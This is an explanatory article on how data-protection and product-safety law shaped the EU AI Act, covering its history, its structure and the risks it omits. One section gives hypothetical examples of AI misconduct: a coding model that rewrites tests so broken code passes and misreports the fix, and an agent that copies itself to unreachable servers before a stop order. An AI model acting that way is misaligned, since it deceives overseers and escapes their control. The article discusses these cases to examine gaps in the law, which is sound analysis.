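# How data-protection thinking shaped the EU AI Act and which risks it left out

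## What are the GDPR, EU product-safety law and the AI Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It draws on two older bodies of European law. One protects personal data and fundamental rights, and its best-known statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The other, product-safety law, keeps unsafe goods, from toys to medical devices, off the European market.

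### Personal data and fundamental rights

Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). The European Commission's *Data protection explained* gives examples including names, hospital records, IP addresses and the advertising identifier of a phone. Encrypted data still counts if someone can use it to re-identify the person. "Processing" includes collecting, storing and consulting data, and even shredding the paper that holds it. The rules apply whatever the technology, so they cover a card index in alphabetical order as well as a database.

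Most duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how data are processed. In the Commission's example, a brewery hires a payroll company. The brewery is the controller because it tells the payroll company when to pay wages, who has left and who has had a raise. The payroll company runs the computers and holds the files, but it is only a "processor" because it acts on the brewery's instructions. A controller needs a lawful ground for what it does, may generally use data only for the purposes it collected them for, and should hold no more than those purposes require. Data subjects can ask to see their data, have mistakes corrected and demand erasure. They also have rights concerning profiling and automated decisions about them.

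Independent authorities in each member state enforce these rules, and governments may not give them instructions. The authorities can order companies to change their practices and can fine them. Some have already used these powers against AI companies. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* describes how Italy's authority, the Garante, opened proceedings against the suppliers of ChatGPT and DeepSeek and required them to fix what it saw as breaches of data-protection principles.

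The GDPR is being revised. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that the member states' governments had agreed their position on simplifying it. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and streamline the rules on AI training. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

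Data protection is also a right in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, alongside privacy, non-discrimination and many others. The Charter took full legal effect on 1 December 2009, according to *What are fundamental rights?* by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). It binds the EU's own institutions, but FRA's *Article 51* explains that it binds member states only when they implement EU law. The Charter does not list companies among those it binds, so it mostly affects companies that build AI indirectly, through laws such as the GDPR that turn rights into duties. Some Charter rights do apply directly between private parties. The European e-Justice Portal's *Part III* discusses a 2014 case in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that one private party can invoke the ban on age discrimination against another, but refused the same effect to workers' right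 to information and consultation. Most Charter rights can also be limited, provided that a law sets out the limits and they are necessary and proportionate.

### How the EU keeps a toy safe

EU product-safety law sets broad requirements and leaves the detail to technical standards. For toys, the Council of the EU lists requirements on physical and mechanical properties, electrical properties, flammability, hygiene, chemicals and radioactivity. *Call for Evidence on the Revision of the New Legislative Framework*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, explains that legislators write the essential requirements and experts work out the standards. Manufacturers have good reason to follow these standards, because a toy that meets the published ones legally counts as meeting the requirements they cover. This rule is in the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, which is reproduced in EdLaw's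 *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*.

Before the doll goes on sale, its manufacturer must assess its safety. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the new regulation requires the manufacturer to consider both the hazards and a child's possible exposure to them, including exposure to several chemicals at once. This version will largely apply only from August 2030, according to another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), but the basic scheme is much older. The manufacturer then puts the letters CE on the toy or its packaging. This mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product conforms to the law, though people sometimes mistake it for government approval. Many products carry it without any outside body having examined them.

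The scheme therefore continues after the sale. Market surveillance authorities inspect goods in shops and at the border, and they can have dangerous ones withdrawn or recalled. Despite CE marking, toys were the second most notified product in the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous consumer goods in 2023, the Council reports.

In 2008 the EU turned this pattern into a template for future laws, the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists 30 laws that follow the template or are based on it, including the AI Act and laws on toys, lifts, ecodesign and cybersecurity.

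### What the AI Act does

Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart". Like a toymaker, a provider of risky AI must meet requirements, check the product before sale and attach a CE mark. But the Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so it covers both unfair rejections by recruitment software and faulty surgical robots.

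The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Its top category covers practices it considers unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, which lawmakers added in July 2026, covers AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

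Most of the Act's text is about the next category, high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it performs a safety function in a product already covered by safety law, such as a medical device, or because it is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight sensitive areas and includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness and certain police uses. Providers must manage risks, maintain the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack. In most cases the provider checks its own compliance (the conformity assessment). Some organisations that use these systems must separately assess the effect on fundamental rights.

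A lighter set of rules covers transparency. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text as artificial. Other AI systems are largely free of obligations under the Act, apart from a mild duty to support AI literacy among staff. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it expected these systems to make up 85% of all AI systems, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The proposal dates from April 2021, well before ChatGPT, so the estimate may be a poor guide to the AI in use now.

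The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many different products. Sorting by use does not work for these models because they have no single use. The first draft of the Act left them out, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. All providers of such models must provide some documentation and respect copyright law. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk", which in the Act means a large-scale risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them.

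### Models and systems, providers and deployers

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. It needs other parts, such as a user interface, before it can be used as a system. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a large language model. The legal definition of a system, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers machines that work "with varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, have no category of their own. The European Commission considers the definitions of system and general-purpose model enough to cover them, because an agent typically contains such a model and has some form of interface.

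The provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses a system in its work, rather than for personal purposes such as editing holiday photos at home. Many of the provider's duties begin with "placing on the market" or "putting into service". The first term means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. The second means supplying a system for first use by a deployer or by the provider itself. A system's legal classification largely depends on its "intended purpose", as the provider describes it in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

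A company's role under the AI Act can change with how it uses a system. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* gives the example of an online marketplace, SillyMarket (the deployer), that uses a customer-service chatbot from RandomCorp (the provider). If someone at SillyMarket turns the chatbot into a tool for mediating disputes between buyers and sellers, a high-risk use that RandomCorp had not foreseen, SillyMarket takes on the provider's obligations for it. In a further example, RandomCorp builds its own high-risk system using a model from a third firm, ModelCorp. RandomCorp is responsible for that system and cannot blame ModelCorp's model, even if it has little power to change the model. This is one reason the Act requires model providers to give information to the companies that build on their models.

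National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems that the models' developers build on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, also acts as their market surveillance authority. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

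### What applies when

The Act takes effect in stages. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for AI in regulated products, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law is known as the AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The dates below include these changes and come mainly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

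| Date | What starts to apply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | Applies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; start of enforcement, including for general-purpose models | Applies |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 | Applies, since this month |
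| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | Still to come |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III | Still to come |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Still to come |

So the chapter that lawmakers added late is already in force, but the high-risk rules at the centre of the original design do not yet apply. When they do, they will not cover much of what is already on sale, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the AI Omnibus, this exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. If the system is meant for public authorities, however, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

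### AI that acts against its makers' wishes

Article 3 of the Act has 68 numbered definitions. None defines autonomy, deception or loss of control, although the word "autonomy" appears in the definition of an AI system.

Autonomy is an AI system's ability to pursue a task over many steps without human direction. An agent asked to arrange a business trip might compare flights, pay for one and rebook if the airline cancels, all before anyone checks its work.

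A model deceives its developers, testers or users when its behaviour gives them a false picture of what it does or can do. For example, a coding model that fails to repair a program might rewrite the test so that the broken program passes, and report the repair as done.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an operator might order an agent to stop after it has already started copies of itself on servers the operator cannot reach.

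Autonomy on its own is often what the customer is paying for. It is harder to handle in combination with the other two, and here the older legal traditions offer limited help, because both trace harm to the choices of a person or company. Under the GDPR, that is the controller, who chose the purpose of the processing. Under product law, it is the manufacturer, who chose the design. The AI Act's counterpart is the provider, who describes what the system is for. An agent that hides its actions or carries on after an order to stop is doing something that no one wrote into that description.

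It is unclear whether a law built to protect people from decisions and defective products can also deal with AI that acts against its makers' wishes. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council listed "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk rules address, alongside bias, inaccuracy, outside attacks and lack of transparency. A regulator could interpret that phrase broadly. The chapter on general-purpose AI, with its broad notion of systemic risk, may cover even more.

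## How did EU lawmakers come to treat AI risk as a matter of rights and product safety?

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution for the Parliament titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). The draft warned that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, Delvaux wrote, this might threaten their ability to control their own creation, and perhaps even "the survival of the species".

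The Parliament's legal affairs committee cut most of this. Its January 2017 version, the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), kept only "a possibility that in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The committee removed the date and any hint of why the possibility might matter. The full Parliament adopted the same wording on 16 February 2017.

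Most of the European Parliament's adopted resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is about who pays when a robot hurts someone. The existing liability rules worked if the victim could trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learned from its own experience might do something nobody had foreseen, and then the victim might have nobody to claim from. The committee's text also called for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times" and for research into long-term risks. An annex with a model licence for robot designers recommended kill switches.

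Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and compensation funds. It also asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause, an idea that became notorious and was never adopted. Insurance makes sense for a delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian, but not for the scenario in Delvaux's draft, where the harm might be impossible to repair. Parliament also defined a smart robot as having at least some physical body, which would have excluded today's software agents.

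Two other requests from Parliament cited the treaty articles that later became the AI Act's legal basis. Parliament wanted the rules on robotics to be consistent with the GDPR and with Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers data protection. It also asked the Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, to draft a law under Article 114, which covers the single market.

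### Trust as a selling point

The European Commission published its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply. Much of it is about investment. Private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, and the Commission wanted public and private investment together to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020.

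Europe could not easily outspend the United States, so the Commission sought an advantage in the GDPR. It argued that strict data protection would build trust, which would give European companies "a competitive edge". In its strategy, the Commission cited rights that people were about to gain over automated decisions, such as the right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. It also promised ethics guidelines based on the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

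The Commission discussed unexpected behaviour by machines separately, under safety and liability. It noted that advanced robots and connected devices might act in ways "not envisaged at the time when the system was first put into operation". It said that EU safety law already dealt with a product's intended use and its foreseeable misuse. Both terms describe what people do with a product, so they fit less well when the product itself behaves unexpectedly. The Commission did promise to report on gaps in the safety and liability rules by mid-2019.

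By the spring of 2018, EU lawmakers were already treating privacy and discrimination as matters of fundamental rights, and machines that behave unpredictably as a matter of product safety.

### What the experts could agree on

In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write the ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. According to slides that one member, the philosopher Metzinger (2019), prepared for a European Parliament event, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry members, half the group, because they included lobbying associations. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, complained to them that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

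That makes it a little surprising that the group built its guidelines on fundamental rights. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, offers an explanation in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members had nine months to reach consensus and came from such different fields that even "bias" meant one thing to a computer scientist and another to an ethicist. Fundamental rights gave them common ground. In its first draft, the group also wrote that decades of applying these rights would reduce uncertainty for investors and innovators.

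The AI HLEG's members had no such common ground on the long-term future of AI. Their December 2018 *Draft Ethics Guidelines* acknowledged this disagreement at the start of a subsection called "Potential longer-term concerns". The subsection argued that some scenarios might be very improbable, but the harm could be so great that it was worth spending money to understand them better. Its examples were conscious AI, AI that makes its own moral judgements and acts on them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI usually means a system that can handle any intellectual task a person can. A footnote warned that a self-improving system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". Its goals might change as it built its own successors.

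The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, kept a short paragraph under the section's old title, which recommends assessing these concerns regularly because of their potential impact. They moved the scenarios to a footnote and dropped the explanation of how a self-improving system might drift away from its designers' values. Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had "disappeared completely", leaving a footnote which said that some members took such scenarios seriously and many others found them unrealistic. This slightly overstates the change, since the short paragraph remains.

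The group also rewrote its treatment of autonomy, though this change attracted less notice. One of the draft's ten requirements, "Governance of AI Autonomy", included a five-level scale. A system on the fourth level could take a set of goals and plan how to reach them, which is close to what people now call an agent. Systems with more autonomy needed more testing and stricter governance. The final guidelines have seven requirements, and the corresponding one, "human agency and oversight", emphasizes people's ability to supervise a system. It similarly requires stricter testing where people can exercise less oversight. The two versions often have the same effect in practice, but they differ when a system can appear well supervised without being so.

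### Who removed the red lines?

Metzinger, who taught at the University of Mainz, was supposed to identify "red lines" for the group with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. These were things that nobody in Europe should do with AI under any circumstances. The two held workshops and identified several, including research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger says others undid this work.

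According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. Klöver and Fanta report that the final version does not contain the words "red lines" or "non-negotiable" and instead refers to "concerns" and "tensions" to weigh against one another. Pachl told them that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group DigitalEurope, had made sure that "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

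Metzinger called this sort of thing "ethics washing", meaning ethical debates held to delay or replace regulation. In an op-ed, extracts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and criticised them for ignoring long-term risks, but also judged them the best in the world on the subject. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger with passages that were later cut, endorsed the criticism in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

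Smuha remembers it differently. The guidelines needed consensus, so no camp could impose its views. Any member, including Metzinger, could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but nobody did. On the most controversial points, such as AGI, members often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. They argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of the last meeting. Most accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but members disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were examples of such risks.

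Smuha also points to a sentence in the final text that resembles a red line, though it isn't labelled as one. The group wrote that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, people should not develop or use the AI system in that form. This sets some limit, but a weaker one than a list of banned uses, because it leaves companies to decide when they have reached that point.

Both witnesses had a stake, since Metzinger had lost the argument and Smuha had been responsible for making the process work. Their accounts conflict less than they first seem to, because they mostly concern different deletions. The evidence of pressure from industry concerns the red lines, but Klöver and Fanta's own article names two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who reportedly threatened to leave the group if the passage on long-term risk stayed. The best-documented opposition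 to the AGI scenarios therefore came from people who worked on AI ethics, which makes it harder to blame lobbyists for the deletion of those scenarios.

In June 2019 the same experts, in their policy recommendations, asked the Commission to explore binding rules on their "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory oversight before the release of AI that could significantly affect people's lives. When the Commission proposed a law in April 2021, most of Metzinger's red lines returned in some form, this time in rules meant to be binding, but self-improving AI did not. The proposal included a ban on social scoring by public authorities, limits on facial recognition by the police and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

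### The White Paper

Ursula von der Leyen, who became President of the European Commission in December 2019, had promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. In February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a document that sets out ideas for consultation. At the start of the paper, the Commission named the risks as opaque decisions, discrimination, "intrusion in our private lives" and criminal use. It later grouped the main risks under fundamental rights (including personal data, privacy and non-discrimination), safety, and liability.

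These were the same issues as in 2018, but now the Commission attached a plan. AI would count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where serious harm was likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment system would meet the first condition but not the second. High-risk systems would need good training data, records, clear information for users, accuracy and human oversight, and they would have to be checked for all of this before going on the market. Most of these requirements are now in the AI Act, and the next section covers their origins in data-protection law.

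Two months later, two ethicists in the expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

### Five ways to regulate AI

Before proposing a major law, the Commission has to compare alternatives in an impact assessment. The one for the AI Act, published with the proposal on 21 April 2021, began from six problems. Risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights came first. The others were weak powers for the authorities, legal uncertainty for companies, public mistrust, and the prospect of different rules in every member state. The Commission's staff then compared these options:

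| Option | What the EU would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Set up a voluntary labelling scheme |
| 2 | Write separate rules for particular sectors or uses |
| 3 | Pass one law for all sectors, with binding requirements for high-risk AI |
| 3+ | Do the same, and encourage voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
| 4 | Pass one law with binding requirements for all AI |

The European Commission chose Option 3+, which combined binding rules for high-risk AI systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. A voluntary label would not have bound the companies most likely to cause harm, and separate laws for each sector risked leaving gaps and contradictions. Option 4, which imposed binding rules on all AI systems, would have put a spam filter through much the same procedure as a system for screening job applicants, at considerable cost for little extra safety.

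The reasoning is hard to fault as a way of choosing between these five options, which differ in how much AI the law would cover and how binding it would be. But none of them would impose stricter rules on a system because it is more capable. That omission is easier to criticise now than it was then, when GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model, was less than a year old and few lawmakers expected one model to be built into thousands of products.

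The cost estimates give a good idea of the sort of AI the staff had in mind. The staff assumed that an average high-risk system would sell for about €170,000. Compliance would add €6,000–7,000, and verification perhaps another €3,000–7,500. These figures are plausible for a tool that a software company builds for hospitals or personnel departments, but they hardly apply to models that cost many millions to train.

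The staff did discuss how AI differs from ordinary software, including its opacity, unpredictability and autonomous behaviour. Opacity means that people often cannot tell how a system got from its input to its output, so a rejected applicant may be unable to show that the system discriminated, and an authority may be unable to check. The staff worried about unpredictability because some systems keep learning after they are sold, so a product could pass its safety checks and then change. Autonomous behaviour meant producing results with little or no human intervention, which could create hazards that existing safety rules had not anticipated.

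In the explanatory memorandum to the proposal, the Commission connected these features with the Charter, writing that AI's "opacity, complexity, dependency on data, autonomous behaviour" could harm a number of fundamental rights. It treated autonomy as one of the reasons someone might be injured or face an unfair decision they could not challenge. Documentation, logs and human oversight are reasonable remedies for those problems. They are designed for systems that are hard to understand, and they become less reliable if a system misleads its overseers.

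### Two articles of the treaty

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty article mentions AI. The EU also has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, because the Charter states that it does not extend the EU's powers. The Commission therefore had to base its proposal on articles written for other purposes.

Most of the AI Act is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Parliament and the Council to harmonise national laws so that the single market works better. Such a law can also protect people, and when the Commission proposes one on health, safety, the environment or consumer protection, it must aim for a high level of protection. But the law must actually improve how the market works. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a ban on tobacco advertising that extended to ashtrays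 and parasols in cafés, because banning those did not help trade between member states.

The market argument for an EU law on AI was that member states had begun to consider their own rules, and a company selling recruitment software might soon have to satisfy 27 different sets. The product-safety model suited this argument because the EU had developed it to deal with the same problem in other goods. Relying on the argument also means that even the Act's protections against discrimination by employers or banks are legally based on the smooth running of the single market.

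Article 16 is narrower. It allows EU rules on how EU bodies, and member states acting within the scope of EU law, process personal data, and on the free movement of such data. The GDPR is based on it. In the 2021 proposal, the Commission needed it specifically to limit police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places. Police who scan a crowd are not selling a product or service, so the market article was an awkward basis for restricting them. Using Article 16 also meant that Denmark's and Ireland's special treaty arrangements on policing and justice limit how far this part of the law binds them.

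The treaties left room for a law on loss of control. Article 114 can cover dangers that the Commission did not have in mind in 2021, as long as differing national rules on them would obstruct trade, and lawmakers did not need a new treaty article when they later added general-purpose models and systemic risk to the Act. However, Article 114 makes a product's arrival on the market the natural point for legal duties to begin. That is a good time to check a toy, but by then a capable model might already have caused problems inside the company that built it.

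## Which parts of the AI Act come from data-protection law?

The AI Act takes some of its vocabulary directly from the GDPR. Both laws define "profiling", for instance, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as predicting how well they will work or whether they will repay a loan. Under the AI Act, a system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a minor task, such as sorting documents by type, but never if it profiles people.

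Other resemblances are harder to trace. In the table below, "documented" means that the provision refers to the GDPR or repeats its distinctive wording. "Likely" means that the GDPR is a plausible model, though lawmakers could have found the idea elsewhere. "Doubtful" means that the two provisions deal with similar matters but probably have different origins.

| Subject | GDPR | AI Act | Descent from the GDPR |
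|---|---|---|---|
| Reach beyond the EU | Companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour (Article 3) | Providers abroad that supply the EU, and companies abroad whose AI output someone uses in the EU (Article 2) | Likely |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (Article 83) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Article 99) | Likely |
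| Impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment (Article 35) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Documented |
| Explanation of decisions | Information about the logic of automated decisions (Articles 15 and 22) | Explanation of decisions that rely on high-risk AI (Article 86) | Documented |
| Human involvement | Human intervention in automated decisions (Article 22) | Human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14) | Likely |
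| Reporting failures | Data breaches, within 72 hours (Article 33) | Serious incidents, within 15 days at most (Article 73) | Doubtful |
| Data quality | Accurate data, and no more than necessary (Article 5) | Relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible (Article 10) | Doubtful |
| Sensitive data | Generally off limits, with exceptions (Article 9) | An exception for detecting and correcting bias (Article 4a) | Documented |

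### Reach and fines

The AI Act covers systems outside the EU if someone in the EU uses their output, and this rule is more likely modelled on the GDPR than on product law. The GDPR applies to a company in Texas that tracks the online behaviour of people in France, even if it has no office in Europe. Without the AI Act's rule, a Belgian bank could send its loan applications to a contractor overseas and get back scores from a system that breaks the Act's requirements. Ordinary product law hardly needs such a rule, since a toy has to be in Europe to hurt a child there. Product law is enough to explain why the Act also covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, because a toy from China has always had to meet the same safety rules as one from Germany.

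The AI Act bases its fines on worldwide turnover, as the GDPR does, whereas product-safety laws usually leave penalties to the member states. The GDPR made such fines well known, but EU competition law had already used them for decades, with a cap of 10%. The AI Act's top rate applies only to prohibited practices. Most other breaches carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, and for small companies the maximum is the lower of the two.

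### Two impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller describes its plans, considers whether they are necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and decides how to reduce them. If the risk stays high, the controller must consult the data-protection authority before going ahead.

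The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) follows a similar pattern. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people could be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions.

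The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights had recommended something like it in 2020, and the European Parliament added it in 2023 for nearly all deployers of high-risk systems. Negotiators then reduced the list of deployers who must do one. They also linked the FRIA to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in the text of Article 27, so the connection counts as documented. In the AI Omnibus, the Parliament and Council amended the article so that a deployer that has already dealt with a point in its DPIA may refer to the relevant passage or copy it into the FRIA.

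The FRIA also has sources outside the GDPR. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a guidance note for EU-funded researchers, Mantelero (2026) traces it to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should examine how their activities affect people's rights. This helps explain why the FRIA covers the whole Charter, even when the problem has little to do with data.

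The FRIA is weaker than the DPIA in two respects. Article 27 does not require the deployer to consider whether it needs the system at all, and a deployer that finds serious risks has to report them but does not have to consult anyone before going ahead. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, found that organisations that must do both assessments face duplication and uncertainty because the two differ in scope, procedure and supervising authority.

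The AI Office published a draft questionnaire for deployers on 16 November 2026, announced in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It comes with a note on who must complete it and when, and the AI Office plans an online version that will be easier to fill in. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers could also volunteer to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems before the duty begins in December 2027.

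### Decisions by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can usually give their view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

Article 86 of the AI Act has a similar threshold. A person can demand an explanation of a decision that "produces legal effects or similarly significantly affects" them (RGPD, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). This wording almost certainly comes from the GDPR. The deployer must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection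 Supervisor (EDPS) had suggested a right to explanation in their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). The consumer organisation BEUC also takes some credit for the right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR's. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right. But it fills one gap in the GDPR by covering decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. A company can often avoid the GDPR's Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision.

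Human oversight under Article 14 is less closely connected to data-protection law. A provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The EDPB and EDPS saw this as a way to protect the GDPR's right to avoid fully automated decisions. But the Commission's expert group had also made oversight one of its seven requirements in 2019, so data protection was one influence among several. The human's role also differs between the two laws. Under the GDPR, a rejected applicant can have a person review their case, while the overseer under the AI Act monitors the system and the applicant has no right to speak to them.

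### Incidents, data and bias

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to an authority, much as the GDPR requires them to report data breaches. The GDPR allows 72 hours, while the AI Act allows 15 days in general, ten if someone has died, and two for some of the gravest cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices also uses limits of 15, ten and two days, which suggests that it was the model for the AI Act's deadlines. When a data breach poses a high risk to people, the GDPR also requires the company to tell them, whereas Article 73 of the AI Act contains no duty to tell the people an AI system has harmed.

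The data-governance rules in Article 10 can conflict with the GDPR's requirement to collect as little personal data as possible. They require data that represent everyone the system will be used on, so a developer may have to collect more.

The conflict is sharpest over bias. To check whether its software rejects people of Turkish origin more often than others, a company has to know who is of Turkish origin. But the GDPR treats data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects as a special category, which companies generally may not use. In the original Act, lawmakers made an exception so that providers of high-risk systems could test for and correct bias. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

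The conditions are strict. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also limit access, use protections such as pseudonyms, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Under the wider permission, a provider of a lower-risk system may look for bias but does not have to. The new rule is a documented link with the GDPR, but an unusual one, because lawmakers were loosening the older law's restrictions to protect people from discrimination.

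### How much of the Act is about identifiable people?

*Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Seven mainly concern the treatment of identifiable people, such as pupils, job applicants, borrowers, suspects and asylum seekers. The last is a partial exception because it includes AI that influences elections, which can work without identifying individual voters.

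The clear exception is critical infrastructure, meaning AI used as a safety component in roads, digital networks or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Lawmakers evidently also saw it as different, since they excluded it from both the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and the right to explanation. This makes some sense, because AI that controls a water pump doesn't make decisions about individuals. But its failure could hurt more people than a biased exam-grading system could.

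Similarly, seven of the nine practices prohibited by Article 5 mainly concern identifiable people: social scoring, predicting crimes from someone's profile, scraping faces for databases, emotion recognition at work or school, sorting people by sensitive traits using biometrics, live facial recognition by the police, and the sexual images covered by the new ban. The other two are harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, either of which a chatbot could do without knowing the victim's name.

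These figures count the categories on a list, not how many systems fall into each. They also leave out high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, where the main danger is physical injury. Still, they show that when lawmakers wrote their own list of sensitive uses, they had in mind an organisation that holds information about someone and treats that person badly.

The ban that took effect this month only partly reflects data-protection law. It covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Those adjectives come almost word for word from the GDPR. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material in which no real child appears.

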